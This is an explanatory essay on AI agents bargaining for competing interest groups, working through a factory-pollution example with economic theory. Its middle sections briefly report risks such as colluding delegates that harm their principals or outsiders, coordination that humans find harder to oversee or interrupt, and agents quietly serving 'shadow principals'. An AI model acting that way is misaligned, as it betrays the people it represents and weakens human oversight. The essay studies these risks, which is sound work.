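# AI agents that bargain on behalf of competing interest groups: feasibility, collusion, misrepresentation and entrenched power

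## What it means for AI agents to bargain on behalf of groups

An AI agent is a computer system that plans a step towards a goal, takes it, observes the result and repeats. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. Organisations use them to write software and answer customers, and some large firms let them negotiate with suppliers. A more ambitious use would be for agents to negotiate agreements with one another on behalf of groups with opposed interests, such as residents and a factory, a union and an employer, or patients and an insurer.

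An interest group is any set of people or organisations with a shared stake in a decision, whether or not they have ever organised. The group is the principal, the party for whom an agent acts. Its agent is an AI delegate if it has authority to negotiate for the group and, within limits, to make commitments on its behalf. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of bargaining over resources with AI help, distinguishes delegates from advisers and coaches by how much initiative the human keeps. A delegate acts without approval at each step, and all the major AI providers now offer products that work this way.

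Before such an agreement binds anyone, the members must form a position and the group must turn it into a mandate, which sets the delegate's goals, priorities and limits, and what it may reveal or concede. The delegate then negotiates with the other side's delegate. In the last step, ratification, the members approve or reject the terms, unless they have agreed beforehand to be bound by what the delegate accepts.

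### A factory and its neighbours

Suppose a factory would gain 12 million from running at higher emissions, and 10,000 neighbouring households would lose 8 million in total, an average of 800 each. Suppose also that the neighbours may refuse. (A different rule on who holds the right to pollute would change what follows.)

If the two sides reach no agreement, emissions stay where they are and nobody gains or loses. This outcome is the disagreement point. Each side also has a reservation value, the worst terms it would accept. The factory would pay up to 12 million, and the households would take no less than 8 million. The difference, 4 million, is the surplus, the total gain from an agreement. Any payment between 8 and 12 million leaves both sides better off, but the surplus alone does not determine the price.

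John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. He derived it from four requirements: the parties should not settle on terms that both could improve, parties in identical positions should get identical results, the units used to measure each side's gains should not matter, and removing options that would not have been chosen should not change the result. With a payment of *p* million, the product is (12 − *p*)(*p* − 8). It is 3 at 9 million, peaks at 4 at 10 million, and falls back to 3 at 11 million. So the factory pays 10 million and each side gains 2 million. The average household receives 1,000 for a loss of 800.

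This is a benchmark that real bargainers need not agree on, and the calculation assumes that everybody knows both the 12 million and the 8 million figures. In practice, each figure is private information that one side knows and the other cannot check. A factory that guessed the households' limit would have a strong incentive to open with an offer of 8.1 million.

### Where the chain can break

Problems can arise before any delegate exists, because the 8 million is a sum of losses that differ between households. Suppose the 1,000 households nearest the chimney lose 4,400 each and the other 9,000 lose 400 each, for the same total. A payment of 10 million shared equally gives every household 1,000. The group gains 2 million overall, but each of the nearest 1,000 households ends up 3,400 worse off. Whoever compiles the group's position can also get it wrong by listening to the loudest members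 or missing the quiet ones. This is one form of misrepresentation, a false picture of a group's interests that the group itself may believe.

A mandate can be incomplete, since no instruction covers every offer the other side might make. A group can also distort its mandate on purpose. The households might tell their delegate to treat 11 million as the least they can accept, hoping to push up the price. Economists call this strategic delegation, where a principal tries to get a better deal by choosing a delegate with different goals from its own or instructing a delegate to pursue such goals. If the factory does the same and sets its ceiling at 9 million, the talks collapse and the two sides lose the 4 million they could have gained from a deal.

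The law offers uncertain help here. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* points out that French law has regulated the *mandat* since 1804. A *mandat* gives another person the power to act in one's name, but only within its terms, and an AI agent is not a person. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is considering digitally signed documents that would verify a user's instructions and the rules an agent must follow, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays a *Financial Times* report of October 2026. Such a document would prove what the mandate was, but not that the group's members wanted it.

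A delegate can lose value during the negotiation in several ways. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which tests LLM agents in supply-chain bargaining, distinguishes the value an agent creates, the value it gives to its counterparty, and the value it destroys by delaying or by accepting terms worse than no deal. The households' delegate would make that last mistake if it accepted 7 million. It might also carelessly reveal the 8 million limit. Or the two delegates might collude, cooperating in a way that harms their principals or people outside the deal, such as a village downwind that sent no delegate. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes a dilemma in which agents that coordinate better could also reach agreements that humans find harder to oversee or interrupt.

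Ratification gives the members a chance to catch all this, provided they can understand the terms and learn what the delegate gave up to get them. It does little about the first problem, because in the chimney example nine households in ten gain from the deal and would presumably vote for it. It is also unsettled how often a delegate should check with its principal during a negotiation. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic is looking into that too. Frequent checks protect the members but use up the time that delegation was supposed to save.

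### The principal-agent problem, with a group and a language model

Economists call the trouble with representatives the principal-agent problem. Someone who relies on another person's work cannot watch all of it, cannot write a contract that covers every situation, and often knows less than the person hired. The agent can therefore serve other ends. A lawyer on an hourly fee may drag out a dispute, and a union negotiator may settle early to stay on good terms with management. The usual remedies appeal to the agent's own interests through a commission, a reputation to protect, or the threat of dismissal.

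A language model collects no fee and has no career, so it lacks some of the temptations that human representatives face, but most of the usual remedies don't work on it either. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, observe that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent whose identity is transient, and that a flaw in a specification repeats in every copy that runs from it. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, also warn of "shadow principals": model providers, advertisers and others whose aims shape an agent's behaviour while its user believes that they alone control it. They argue from economic theory about digital markets, but the concern easily extends to bargaining for groups. If residents bargaining with a factory rented their agent from a company whose largest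 client owned that factory, they would have reason to ask whom the agent served.

Developers train language models to be helpful general-purpose assistants. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) attributes the failures of AI delegates to the gap between that training and the demands of negotiating with a party that has different objectives.

Representing a group is harder than representing one person, since the usual training assumes one user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the standard format labels every human instruction with a single user role, and that feedback training typically reduces preferences to one score. They tested 26 models on simulated workplace tasks. In one, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue, and the model must decide which instructions to follow. In another,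 the model guards a salary database against people who pretend to have clearance. In a third, it arranges a meeting among colleagues who reveal their availability gradually. Leading models frequently failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted, and they leaked more private information as conversations lengthened.

These tests were easier than bargaining for a neighbourhood in one respect, because Yang and colleagues supplied the rule for settling conflicts, such as rank or a list of authorised readers, and checked whether models obeyed it. Ten thousand households have no chief executive who outranks the rest, so someone must first decide how to weigh the interests of the family by the chimney against those of the family a mile away. Yang and colleagues leave that question for later work.

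### Control of one's own delegate, cooperation between delegates

Even an agent that served its group perfectly would still have to deal with the other groups' agents. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, IJCAI 2024) models both problems mathematically. In a delegation game, agents choose moves on behalf of principals, the parties they represent, and each outcome has separate payoffs for the agents and the principals. Failures can arise between an agent and its principal (control) or among the agents (cooperation), and either kind can result from preferences (alignment) or competence (capability). A good outcome therefore depends on four conditions, which are alignment and capability in both control and cooperation.

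| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Each delegate ranks the outcomes as its own principal does | Each delegate gets close to the best result open to it, given what the others do |
| Cooperation | The delegates' preferences agree with one another | The delegates together avoid the losses that self-interested play would cause |

A delegate for the households that valued a quick settlement more than money would fail on individual alignment. One that accepted 7 million because it miscalculated would fail on individual capability. If both delegates served their own side faithfully but held out until the talks broke down, they would fail on collective capability. Opposed interest groups lack collective alignment by definition, because whatever the factory saves on the payment, the households lose. Sourbut and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far the best achievable total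 can fall short of the ideal in which every principal gets its favourite outcome. The closer the principals' preferences are, the tighter the limit. For groups in conflict, the practical questions therefore concern the other three properties.

Each of the four conditions can take any value while the other three are held fixed, so none can substitute for another. For example, good control without cooperation can still lead to a very bad outcome. In a game the paper describes, with two players and two moves each, both agents serve their principals perfectly, yet the principals' combined payoff is close to the worst possible in the only equilibrium (a pair of choices where neither agent could do better by changing only its own).

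With perfect control, and agents that cooperate as well as possible, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning that no alternative would help one without hurting another. It may not produce the largest total payoff, however, unless the agents' scores are also in the same proportion to one another as their principals' stakes. Suppose that no money can change hands in the factory case, and that higher emissions bring one side 12 million and cost the households 8 million. Delegates that maximise the sum of their scores would approve the higher emissions. If the households' delegate counts every million as two, it still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but the sum becomes 12 − 16 = −4 and emissions stay low. The households are better off, but the total is 4 million smaller, which counts as a loss of welfare because "welfare" here is the plain average of payoffs, whoever receives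 them. The Nash solution does not depend on scale in this way. In the version with payments, doubling one side's units doubles the product at every payment, so the product is still largest at a payment of 10 million.

Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations, without language models, on randomly generated games, 25 at each setting. In games with about ten outcomes, alignment affected the principals' welfare more than capability did. They attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The theory gives each agent exactly one principal with settled preferences, and only the agents can act. It covers the negotiation and the delegate's fidelity to its mandate, but not how a group of 10,000 households arrives at a position or whether they may reject the deal afterwards.

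### What exists in late 2026

Firms have gone furthest in using AI agents to bargain. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use them to handle supplier deals at scale, according to a GlobeNewswire (2026) press release about MIT researchers' negotiation contest. Automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers that it could not economically deal with one by one, but *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cautions that gains and systematic errors then both spread across many contracts. Other businesses are warier, and Reid and colleagues, who consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for Australia's industry department, found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connect agents to one another by design. Agents that face outsiders mostly do narrow jobs, such as processing documents or answering queries, under strict guardrails.

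Trials of agents acting for people have been small, and each agent has represented only one person. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Clubic describes a later trial in which agents swapped books on behalf of 201 people. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how thirty Stanford students sent agents into a mock legislature.

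As of October 2026, no union appears to have handed its bargaining to an AI agent, although unions are the most obvious candidates. Unions do bargain about AI. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Where unions use AI themselves, they use it for administrative and research work. UWUA's *AI on the Union Side* (2026), from the American utility workers' union, recommends it for tracking grievances, searching a national database of contracts and answering members' questions. Employers seem to use it similarly. *How AI Will Fundamentally Reshape Work in Labor Relations* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes tools that compare labour agreements, summarise proposals and draft provisions for management. No association or campaign is known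 to have let an AI agent negotiate for it either, but this finding is less certain than the one about unions because a small unpublicised trial would be easy to miss.

There are no actual cases to point to, so the dispute over whether groups should try this draws on theory and on evidence from related settings. Supporters argue that organising 10,000 households over an average loss of 800 is seldom worth anyone's while, and that a cheap delegate could give such groups a voice they have never had. Others doubt that cost was ever the main obstacle, because each side would still hide its reservation value and a delegate cannot make the other side's claims any easier to check. A third view is that the arrangement would entrench existing advantages, making them larger or harder to undo, because the factory can afford the better agent. Stocker and Lehr raise the possibility of an arms race that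 favours whoever has more computing power, data and skill. A fourth position is to replace rival advocates with a mediator, a single system that takes in every side's position and proposes terms without acting for any of them.

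## The case that cheap bargaining would give unorganised groups a voice

Supporters of AI delegates build on an argument about what would happen if bargaining cost nothing. Most economists before 1960 held that a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours should pay for the damage, pay a tax or move elsewhere. Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that stopping the smoke would also harm the factory, and that the two sides might settle the matter between themselves.

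Coase's main example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's crops. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crops a year and three destroy 6, and each ton is worth $1. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer would offer up to $3 to be rid of the third steer, so keeping it means turning down $3. Either way, the cattle-raiser keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3. The law affects who ends up richer, but it doesn't change the size of the herd as long as bargaining costs nothing. Later economists named this result the Coase theorem.

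Coase himself called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. Somebody has to find the people affected, tell them what is on offer, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. The costs of doing this are called transaction costs, and a deal goes ahead only if it creates more value than they use up. The factory and its 10,000 neighbouring households have a surplus of 4 million to share, so transaction costs above 400 per household would wipe it out. A few evening meetings, a survey of the damage and a share of a lawyer's bill could easily come to that much. Coase thought government regulation was especially likely to work better than bargaining in cases of smoke, because so many people are involved. AI might lower transaction costs. At 5 per household, they would total 50,000 and leave 3.95 million of the surplus.

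### Why large groups stay unorganised

Even when a campaign would be worth its total cost, someone has to pay for it. The economist Mancur Olson took up this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a campaign costing 50,000 would certainly stop the factory, which could otherwise go ahead. The campaign would save the 10,000 households 8 million in total, 160 times its cost. Yet a household that paid for it alone would spend 50,000 to save itself an average of 800, and even a family beside the chimney would save only 4,400. Split equally, the cost is 5 per household, but somebody must collect it from all of them, and a household that refuses to pay still gets the clean air.

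The factory is one firm with 12 million at stake, so it hires lawyers. If the neighbours' 8 million loss fell on only ten households, each would lose 800,000, and any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign alone. Olson concluded that small groups with concentrated stakes organise readily, while large groups with diffuse stakes usually don't unless they can compel people to contribute or offer members something that outsiders cannot get. Compulsory union membership was one of his examples.

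A cheap delegate would weaken this logic considerably, because a household has little reason to leave the work to others when joining in costs almost nothing. But it would not make threats cheaper to carry out. A union's bargaining power rests on its members' willingness to strike, and a strike costs them wages whoever negotiates. Neighbours can refuse for free if they have a legal right to, but otherwise they may need a lawsuit. The optimists' case is therefore strongest for groups that already have a legal right but cannot afford to use it.

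### Krier's proposal

The most detailed version of the case is Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines agents built on artificial general intelligence, which would be far more capable than today's. He wants many of them, each loyal to a different person, because he thinks a central planner can never know what households know about their own lives.

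Everyone would have an AI agent that learned their preferences through conversation and experience, down to whether they tolerate loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. The agents would then put prices on externalities, the costs that people impose on others without paying for them. Krier imagines a family whose child has asthma. Their agent announces a price for bringing diesel fumes into the street, and a delivery truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needs the fastest route to hospital, the other agents drop the price to zero or even pay to clear the way, whereas a traffic ban would treat both journeys alike.

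In larger disputes, the advocates would form coalitions. Krier imagines 10,000 residents who learn that a factory plans to increase its emissions. Their agents join forces almost instantly and name one non-negotiable price, forming what he calls a "digital union". Such a union could be powerful, but it would have to choose its price well. In the factory example, the households would get three quarters of the surplus if they demanded 11 million, but nothing if they demanded 13 million.

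Individual members might also hold out for absurd sums. To counter this, Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each household privately enters the least it would accept, and software combines the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He expects people to be honest because an inflated entry could cause the deal to fail, though bargaining theory gives reasons to doubt this.

Krier recognises that residents can be the concentrated interest too. When homeowners block new housing, they protect something they can see, while the people who would have lived there pay higher rents elsewhere and may never learn why. He would charge habitual objectors a regular fee proportional to the price they claim. A coalition that vetoed a project would also have to compensate everyone else for their losses, which agents would calculate. This could give a voice to people too scattered for any campaign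 to find, though it also means the factory's neighbours might owe money for objecting.

Krier wants willingness to pay to settle commercial questions, such as delivery routes, and equal votes to settle questions of community values. The boundary is blurred even in his own essay. He lists neighbourhood character as a matter for equal votes, but treats a developer's plan for an ugly building as a search for a price that every homeowner would accept. Agents could switch easily between the two methods, but somebody would have to decide which one applied, and that decision could determine the outcome of the dispute.

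For people who cannot afford an agent, Krier suggests publicly provided agents, similar to public defenders, or vouchers like those Swedish families use for schools. The vouchers would be generous for democratic decisions, healthcare and education, but would not cover disputes over garage parking. Alternatively, everyone could receive the same allowance of computing credits to spend as they liked, so officials would not have to rank their needs. He expects the cost of agents to fall towards zero, and notes that billionaires' phones are no better than anyone else's.

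The state would remain what Krier calls a "framework guarantor". It would define the rights people start with, run the courts that make a haulage company pay its agreed fee, and forbid acts such as releasing a pathogen, for which no price is acceptable. He concedes that a state strong enough to enforce other people's agreements can also break its own promises.

### Markets or politics

Andrew Hall is a political economist at Stanford who runs the research lab Free Systems. In the lab's *Building Political Superintelligence*, he argues that voters are too busy to watch their representatives, who are then free to follow their own ideology, make deals with special interests or do very little. This is a serious problem in local government. Hall told Dave Gilson, in *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (2026), that small and fairly extreme minorities capture school boards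 and city councils because they are the people willing to spend the time.

His remedy is a tireless political delegate for every citizen. It would follow council meetings, flag decisions that affect its owner, file comments on proposed regulations, track what elected representatives do and suggest how to vote. Some delegates might eventually make policy alongside human supervisors. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* makes a similar case for representing people who are absent when a tenants' committee or an online community decides something about them, since no human representative can attend every meeting or remember every nuance.

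In the factory dispute, Krier's agents would sell the neighbours' consent. Hall's agents would tell the neighbours when the permit hearing was, draft their objections and report how each councillor voted. The dispute would then end in a public decision, perhaps without any payment. Hall accepts that many political problems come from conflicts of values that more intelligence cannot resolve, so people might be better informed by his agents but still disagree.

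The choice between prices and votes matters most to the households nearest the chimney, each of which loses eleven times as much as a household farther away. Prices can reflect that difference, whereas equal votes let the mildly affected majority outvote the households that lose most. But the price people will accept also depends on how badly they need the money, a defect that votes don't have. A commenter on Krier's Cosmos Institute essay objected that much of this pricing is already possible and that people hate it.

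Economists who study markets are more cautious than Krier or Hall. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically but leave open whether people would be better off overall. They write about consumers, renters and job-seekers, so their analysis applies to groups only by analogy. Parts of it support the optimists. Cheap agents make it worthwhile to attempt things people would otherwise never try. They could also give someone who buys a house once a decade the skill of someone who trades every day, and a neighbourhood facing its first factory permit has the same disadvantage of inexperience.

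Agents' patience could also help. In standard bargaining models, people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce, but an agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can start early and hold many negotiations at once. The factory's agent can do the same. Shahidi and colleagues also recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making comparison easy. The differences persisted, and firms may respond to shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. A company in a dispute with its neighbours could similarly overwhelm their agents with complicated offers.

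The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is paying for some of the infrastructure that these visions require. *Scaling Trust* (2026), which sets out the thinking behind ARIA's programme, uses Krier's pollution fee as an example. It lists three requirements for agents: knowing and following their users' preferences, being capable enough, and being able to coordinate with agents that have competing goals. The programme, which ARIA says has nearly £50 million in funding, concentrates on coordination and leaves the other two requirements to industry.

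Much of the work concerns cryptography and secure hardware. These tools can let an agent prove a fact without handing over the record behind it, bind itself to a promise, or show that it has deleted what it learned. A family could prove that a doctor had diagnosed their child's asthma while keeping the rest of the medical file private. But the tools could not establish the least money the family would accept to put up with the fumes, because no record contains that figure. The technology is therefore better suited to checking facts and enforcing promises than to revealing such reservation values.

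### Whether some friction is useful

Another reader of Krier's essay objected that some transaction costs are useful, because people's willingness to bear them shows what they really want. A council learns much more about how residents feel from forty who give up an evening to oppose a factory than from ten thousand objections that agents filed overnight. The reader's example was the job market, where AI makes it trivial to send out tailored résumés. Shahidi and colleagues describe the result as congestion, in which employers receive a flood of applications, spend more on screening them and find it harder to choose the right person.

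One reply is that effort has never been a good measure of concern, because it also depends on how much free time people have. A parent who works nights may have the sickest child in the street and never attend a hearing. Hall complains that, with school boards, the existing friction gives power to whoever has time to spare.

Institutions can also restore some barriers to taking part. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to charge for posting and to check that real people are behind accounts. Identity checks would stop one household from posing as fifty, but they would not show which households cared most. Krier's fee on claimed prices might show that. With a 2 per cent fee, a household would pay 88 to claim a loss of 4,400, and 880 if it inflated the claim to 44,000. But some families could easily afford 88, while for others it is a week's food, so the fee would partly replace a test of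 who has spare time with a test of who has spare money. It would be fairer to give everyone an equal allowance of credits to spend on the issues they care about most.

The objection is weaker when the parties are bargaining over real money. A household that turns down 1,000 gives up that sum, which is good evidence of how strongly it feels even if its agent cost nothing to run. Petitions and public consultations don't require people to give up money in this way. The loss of useful friction is therefore a bigger problem for Hall's delegates than for Krier's.

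### What else has to be true

Low costs would benefit the households only if several other conditions also held, and supporters have some kind of answer for most of them.

| Condition | How the factory bargain could go wrong | What supporters propose |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful agents | The households' delegate favours the company that built it | Krier trusts users to abandon disloyal agents; Hall wants something close to a fiduciary duty, with technology that exposes breaches |
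| Efficient deals | Both delegates hold out and the 4 million surplus disappears | Krier relies on bargaining clubs and penalties for extreme demands |
| Roughly equal agents | The factory's better agent takes nearly all the surplus | Krier expects good agents to become cheap for everyone |
| Honest enough claims | The households claim losses of 13 million and the factory walks away | Krier would charge for high claims; ARIA is funding ways to prove facts privately |
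| No harmful collusion | The delegates agree on terms that harm a village downwind | ARIA lists collusion as a risk and has no settled answer |
| Open access | Families without an agent have no say in the coalition's price | Krier proposes vouchers; Shahidi and colleagues want rules that stop dominant firms from shutting out rival agents |

The other side must also be willing to bargain. Another comment on the Cosmos Institute's site pointed out that suppliers often have little to gain from bargaining with consumers, even when refusing might lose them a whole coalition of customers. The commenter recommended fairly large intermediary institutions, but these would require some of the organisation that instant coalitions were supposed to make unnecessary.

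None of these conditions has to hold perfectly. Coase argued that every way of dealing with a harm has costs, including regulation and doing nothing, so the fair comparison is with whatever a group has now. If the factory could otherwise raise its emissions without paying, the households would bear the whole 8 million loss, so any payment that a mediocre delegate won would leave them better off. If they have a right to refuse, a delegate that accepts 7 million leaves them a million worse off than if they had sent no delegate. Many groups also have protection from rules, such as a legal limit on emissions enforced by an inspector. Krier hopes that negotiation will do much of what such rules do today, and where it does, the delegate has to protect the group better than the rules it replaces.

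## The case that bargaining fails for reasons AI does not remove

A sceptic can accept everything Krier expects of cheap agents and still doubt that the deals will follow. In Coase's example, the farmer and the cattle-raiser both know how many tons of crops a steer destroys. If each side knew only its own stake, they could bargain for free and still miss a deal that would benefit them both. Deals among large groups can also fail because any member can hold out or stay away. Some promises are worthless, however little they cost to negotiate, because nobody can enforce them.

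### Why both sides bluff

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object. Each party knows what the object is worth to them, but only the odds on what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in its range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a deal makes sense. Both parties care only about their average gain and don't mind risk. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can then have all four of these properties:

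- Honesty is each side's best policy if the other side is honest.
- Neither side, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts money in.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

The proof covers every bargaining procedure, including ones nobody has invented yet, because any procedure has an honest equivalent with the same results. Economists call this the revelation principle. Suppose two bargainers bluff as well as they can under some set of rules. A machine could instead ask each for its true value and then make the same bluffs on its behalf. Neither would gain by lying to the machine, because it already bluffs in the way that suits each of them best. The principle also applies to two AI delegates that exchange a million messages a second.

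The underlying problem is that getting both sides to be honest costs money. A buyer has no reason to lie if her report cannot affect the price, so suppose she pays the value the seller reports. For the same reason, suppose the seller receives the value the buyer reports. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the buyer pays 0.4, the seller receives 0.7, and an outsider must supply the remaining 0.3. This shortfall always equals the entire gain from the deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that if both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an outsider must contribute at least 1/6 on average to make trade fully efficient. The average gain is also 1/6, so this scheme already requires the smallest possible subsidy.

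Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this case produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this, in which each side names a price and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value *v* asks for (2/3)*v* + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* offers (2/3)*v* + 1/12. A seller with value 0.4 therefore asks for about 0.52 and a buyer with value 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a joint gain of 0.2.

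Bargaining still captures about 84 per cent of the available gains. If *d* is the gap between the two values, its probability density is 1 − *d*, so the available gains are the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Deals go ahead only when *d* is at least 1/4, and integrating from there gives 9/64, which is 27/32 of the total. Only 9 in 16 of the worthwhile deals go ahead, but the missing ones are those with the least at stake. An optimist could fairly call this a good result, particularly for people who would otherwise never have bargained at all.

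A particular deal can still fail. Suppose the factory gains 12 million and its neighbours lose 8 million, but each side thinks the other's figure is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20 million. The neighbours ask for about 10.3 million and the factory offers about 9.7 million. The talks fail and the 4 million surplus is lost, although neither delegate has made a mistake.

Better information could help, although faster bargaining would not. If everyone knew that the factory's gain lay between 11 and 13 million and the households' loss between 7 and 9 million, a fixed price of 10 million would always leave both sides better off. AI systems that estimated harm from air monitors and medical records might narrow the ranges enough for this. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, questions the assumption that the parties don't mind risk. It shows that two parties can trade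 efficiently despite private information if they dislike risk enough, or if money matters sufficiently more to them when they have less of it. Many households fit that description better than a factory does, but this result, too, is about two parties.

### Ten thousand vetoes

Treating the households as one seller makes the arrangement look better than it is, because it assumes that someone already knows their total loss, when each household knows only its own. *Pollution claim settlements under private information* (Rob, 1989) and *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) study bargaining in which everyone affected must agree. If the private values are independent, the chance of reaching an efficient agreement to go ahead falls to zero as the group grows. An example in Mailath and Postlewaite shows that this can happen even when everybody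 knows that going ahead would be efficient.

The factory case shows why. Suppose each household has a one-in-ten chance of losing 4,400 and otherwise loses 400, and only the household knows which. With 10,000 households, total losses are almost certain to be close to 8 million, so the factory could compensate everyone out of its 12 million. But a badly affected household will refuse anything under 4,400. A mildly affected one can claim to be badly affected, and since one claim in 10,000 barely changes the chance of a deal, it will admit to a mild loss only if it would be paid about as much. The scheme must therefore pay every household about 4,400, or 44 million in total, which is more than the factory will agree to.

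Claimants are honest only because they fear wrecking the deal. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) points out that this fear fades as each person's influence shrinks. The paper studies anonymous procedures, which take account of what people report but not who they are. In a large enough group, the outcome of any such procedure stops depending on what anyone wants. Either almost nothing changes, or the group imposes a change that leaves some members worse off.

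Lehrer and Neeman mention the example of American oil companies and landowners, who agreed for decades that pumping separately from the same field was wasteful. Yet in 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, as many as 60 per cent of fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent in Texas had not fully merged their operations. Each owner had private knowledge of what its own share was worth. Some of the delay surely came from ordinary legal costs, which AI might reduce, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of bluffing.

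But neighbours' losses are correlated. If the smoke makes one family ill, the family next door is probably suffering too, so a mediator who has heard from everyone else can partly predict what the last household will say. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, shows that this correlation reverses the result and lets large groups reach the efficient decision. In his best scheme, however, a badly affected household receives money only if every other household also reports being badly affected. If every share of badly affected homes, from none to all, is equally likely, a badly affected household in a group of 10,000 would have about a 1-in-5,000 chance of receiving a payment, which could be as large as 5,000 times its loss.

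Lehrer and Neeman object instead that schemes of this kind require knowledge of what each person believes about the others. If people know a lot about their neighbours but little more than anyone else about the town as a whole, as they assume, anonymous bargaining fails again. An AI delegate that talked to its owner every day might learn these beliefs, but the owner would then have a reason to mislead it.

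A more conventional remedy is to base settlement payments on facts that others can check, such as an address or a diagnosis, which leaves only the unobservable part of each loss to argue over. The group could also give up unanimity and let a majority bind everyone, although some members would then lose by the deal. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, finds that it matters a great deal who holds which rights at the start. Some allocations permit an efficient voluntary agreement, while in other cases slight coercion is enough to reach one.

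### Krier's bargaining club, with numbers

Krier proposes a bargaining club to counter holdouts. Every member receives a common clearing price, so he argues that "padding your number doesn't boost your check". To test this, suppose the members' true costs are equal and total 40, and the project's value to the developer is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100.

If everybody is honest, the club asks for 40 and the developer accepts 60 per cent of the time. But the payment only covers the members' costs, so they gain nothing. Suppose instead that the software sets a common price from the reports, for example by paying everyone the highest minimum that anyone entered. A total ask of *A* gives the members a gain of *A* − 40 with probability (100 − *A*)/100, so their expected gain is largest when *A* is 70. Any member whose report sets the price will therefore report a minimum that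 raises the total to 70, which halves the chance of a deal to 30 per cent.

Paying each member what they asked for is worse. A member who raises their ask keeps the whole increase, while the lower chance of a deal hurts every member. With *n* members, the equilibrium total ask is (100*n* + 40)/(*n* + 1), which is 80 for two members and about 94.5 for ten. With the 10,000 residents of Krier's factory example, about one developer in 17,000 would accept.

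| How the club sets its price | Total ask | Chance of a deal | Members' average gain | Average gain for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest asks | 40 | 60% | 0 | 18 |
| Common price set from the reports | 70 | 30% | 9 | 13.5 |
| Own ask, two members | 80 | 20% | 8 | 10 |
| Own ask, ten members | about 94.5 | about 5.5% | about 3 | about 3.1 |
| Posted price of 50 | 50 | 50% | 5 | 17.5 |

The last row shows how to restore honesty. Before anyone reports their costs, somebody announces a total of 50, or 5 per member, and each member answers yes or no. No answer can change the amount, so members gain nothing by answering falsely. But whoever sets the total must do so without knowing the costs. The example works because each of the ten members has a cost of 4. If nine had costs of 2 and the tenth had a cost of 22, the total cost would still be 40, but the tenth would turn down a share of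 5. Satisfying that member with equal shares would take 220, more than the project could ever be worth.

Krier's fee on high claims would push claims down, but the fee would have to be 60 per cent of the total claim to bring the common-price club's total back to 40. The members would then pay 24 between them for the chance of a deal that gave them no profit, so they would do better to leave the club.

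His intuition about clearing prices holds in ordinary markets. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a long line of research showing that trade approaches full efficiency as buyers and sellers become numerous. No single seller has much power over the price, because buyers can skip anyone who asks too much, as a developer can when any ten of fifty similar plots will do. But a factory bargaining with households over its pollution can't skip any of them, because they all breathe the same air.

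### Staying away from the table

Suppose now that nobody hides anything. Mancur Olson returned to the problem of large groups with Avinash Dixit in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997). They argue that if bargaining is truly voluntary, people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do then bargain.

The campaign in Olson's earlier argument costs 50,000 and would certainly stop the factory. If each household has exactly 800 at stake, 63 households are enough to make the campaign worthwhile, since together they would save 50,400. If exactly 63 join, each pays about 794 to save 800, and none can leave without making the campaign fail. A sixty-fourth would be paying for clean air it was going to get anyway. But no household gains by joining alone, so the outcome where nobody joins is also stable. The successful outcome is also fragile, because if taking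 part cost each household even 7 more, it would no longer be worthwhile for the 63.

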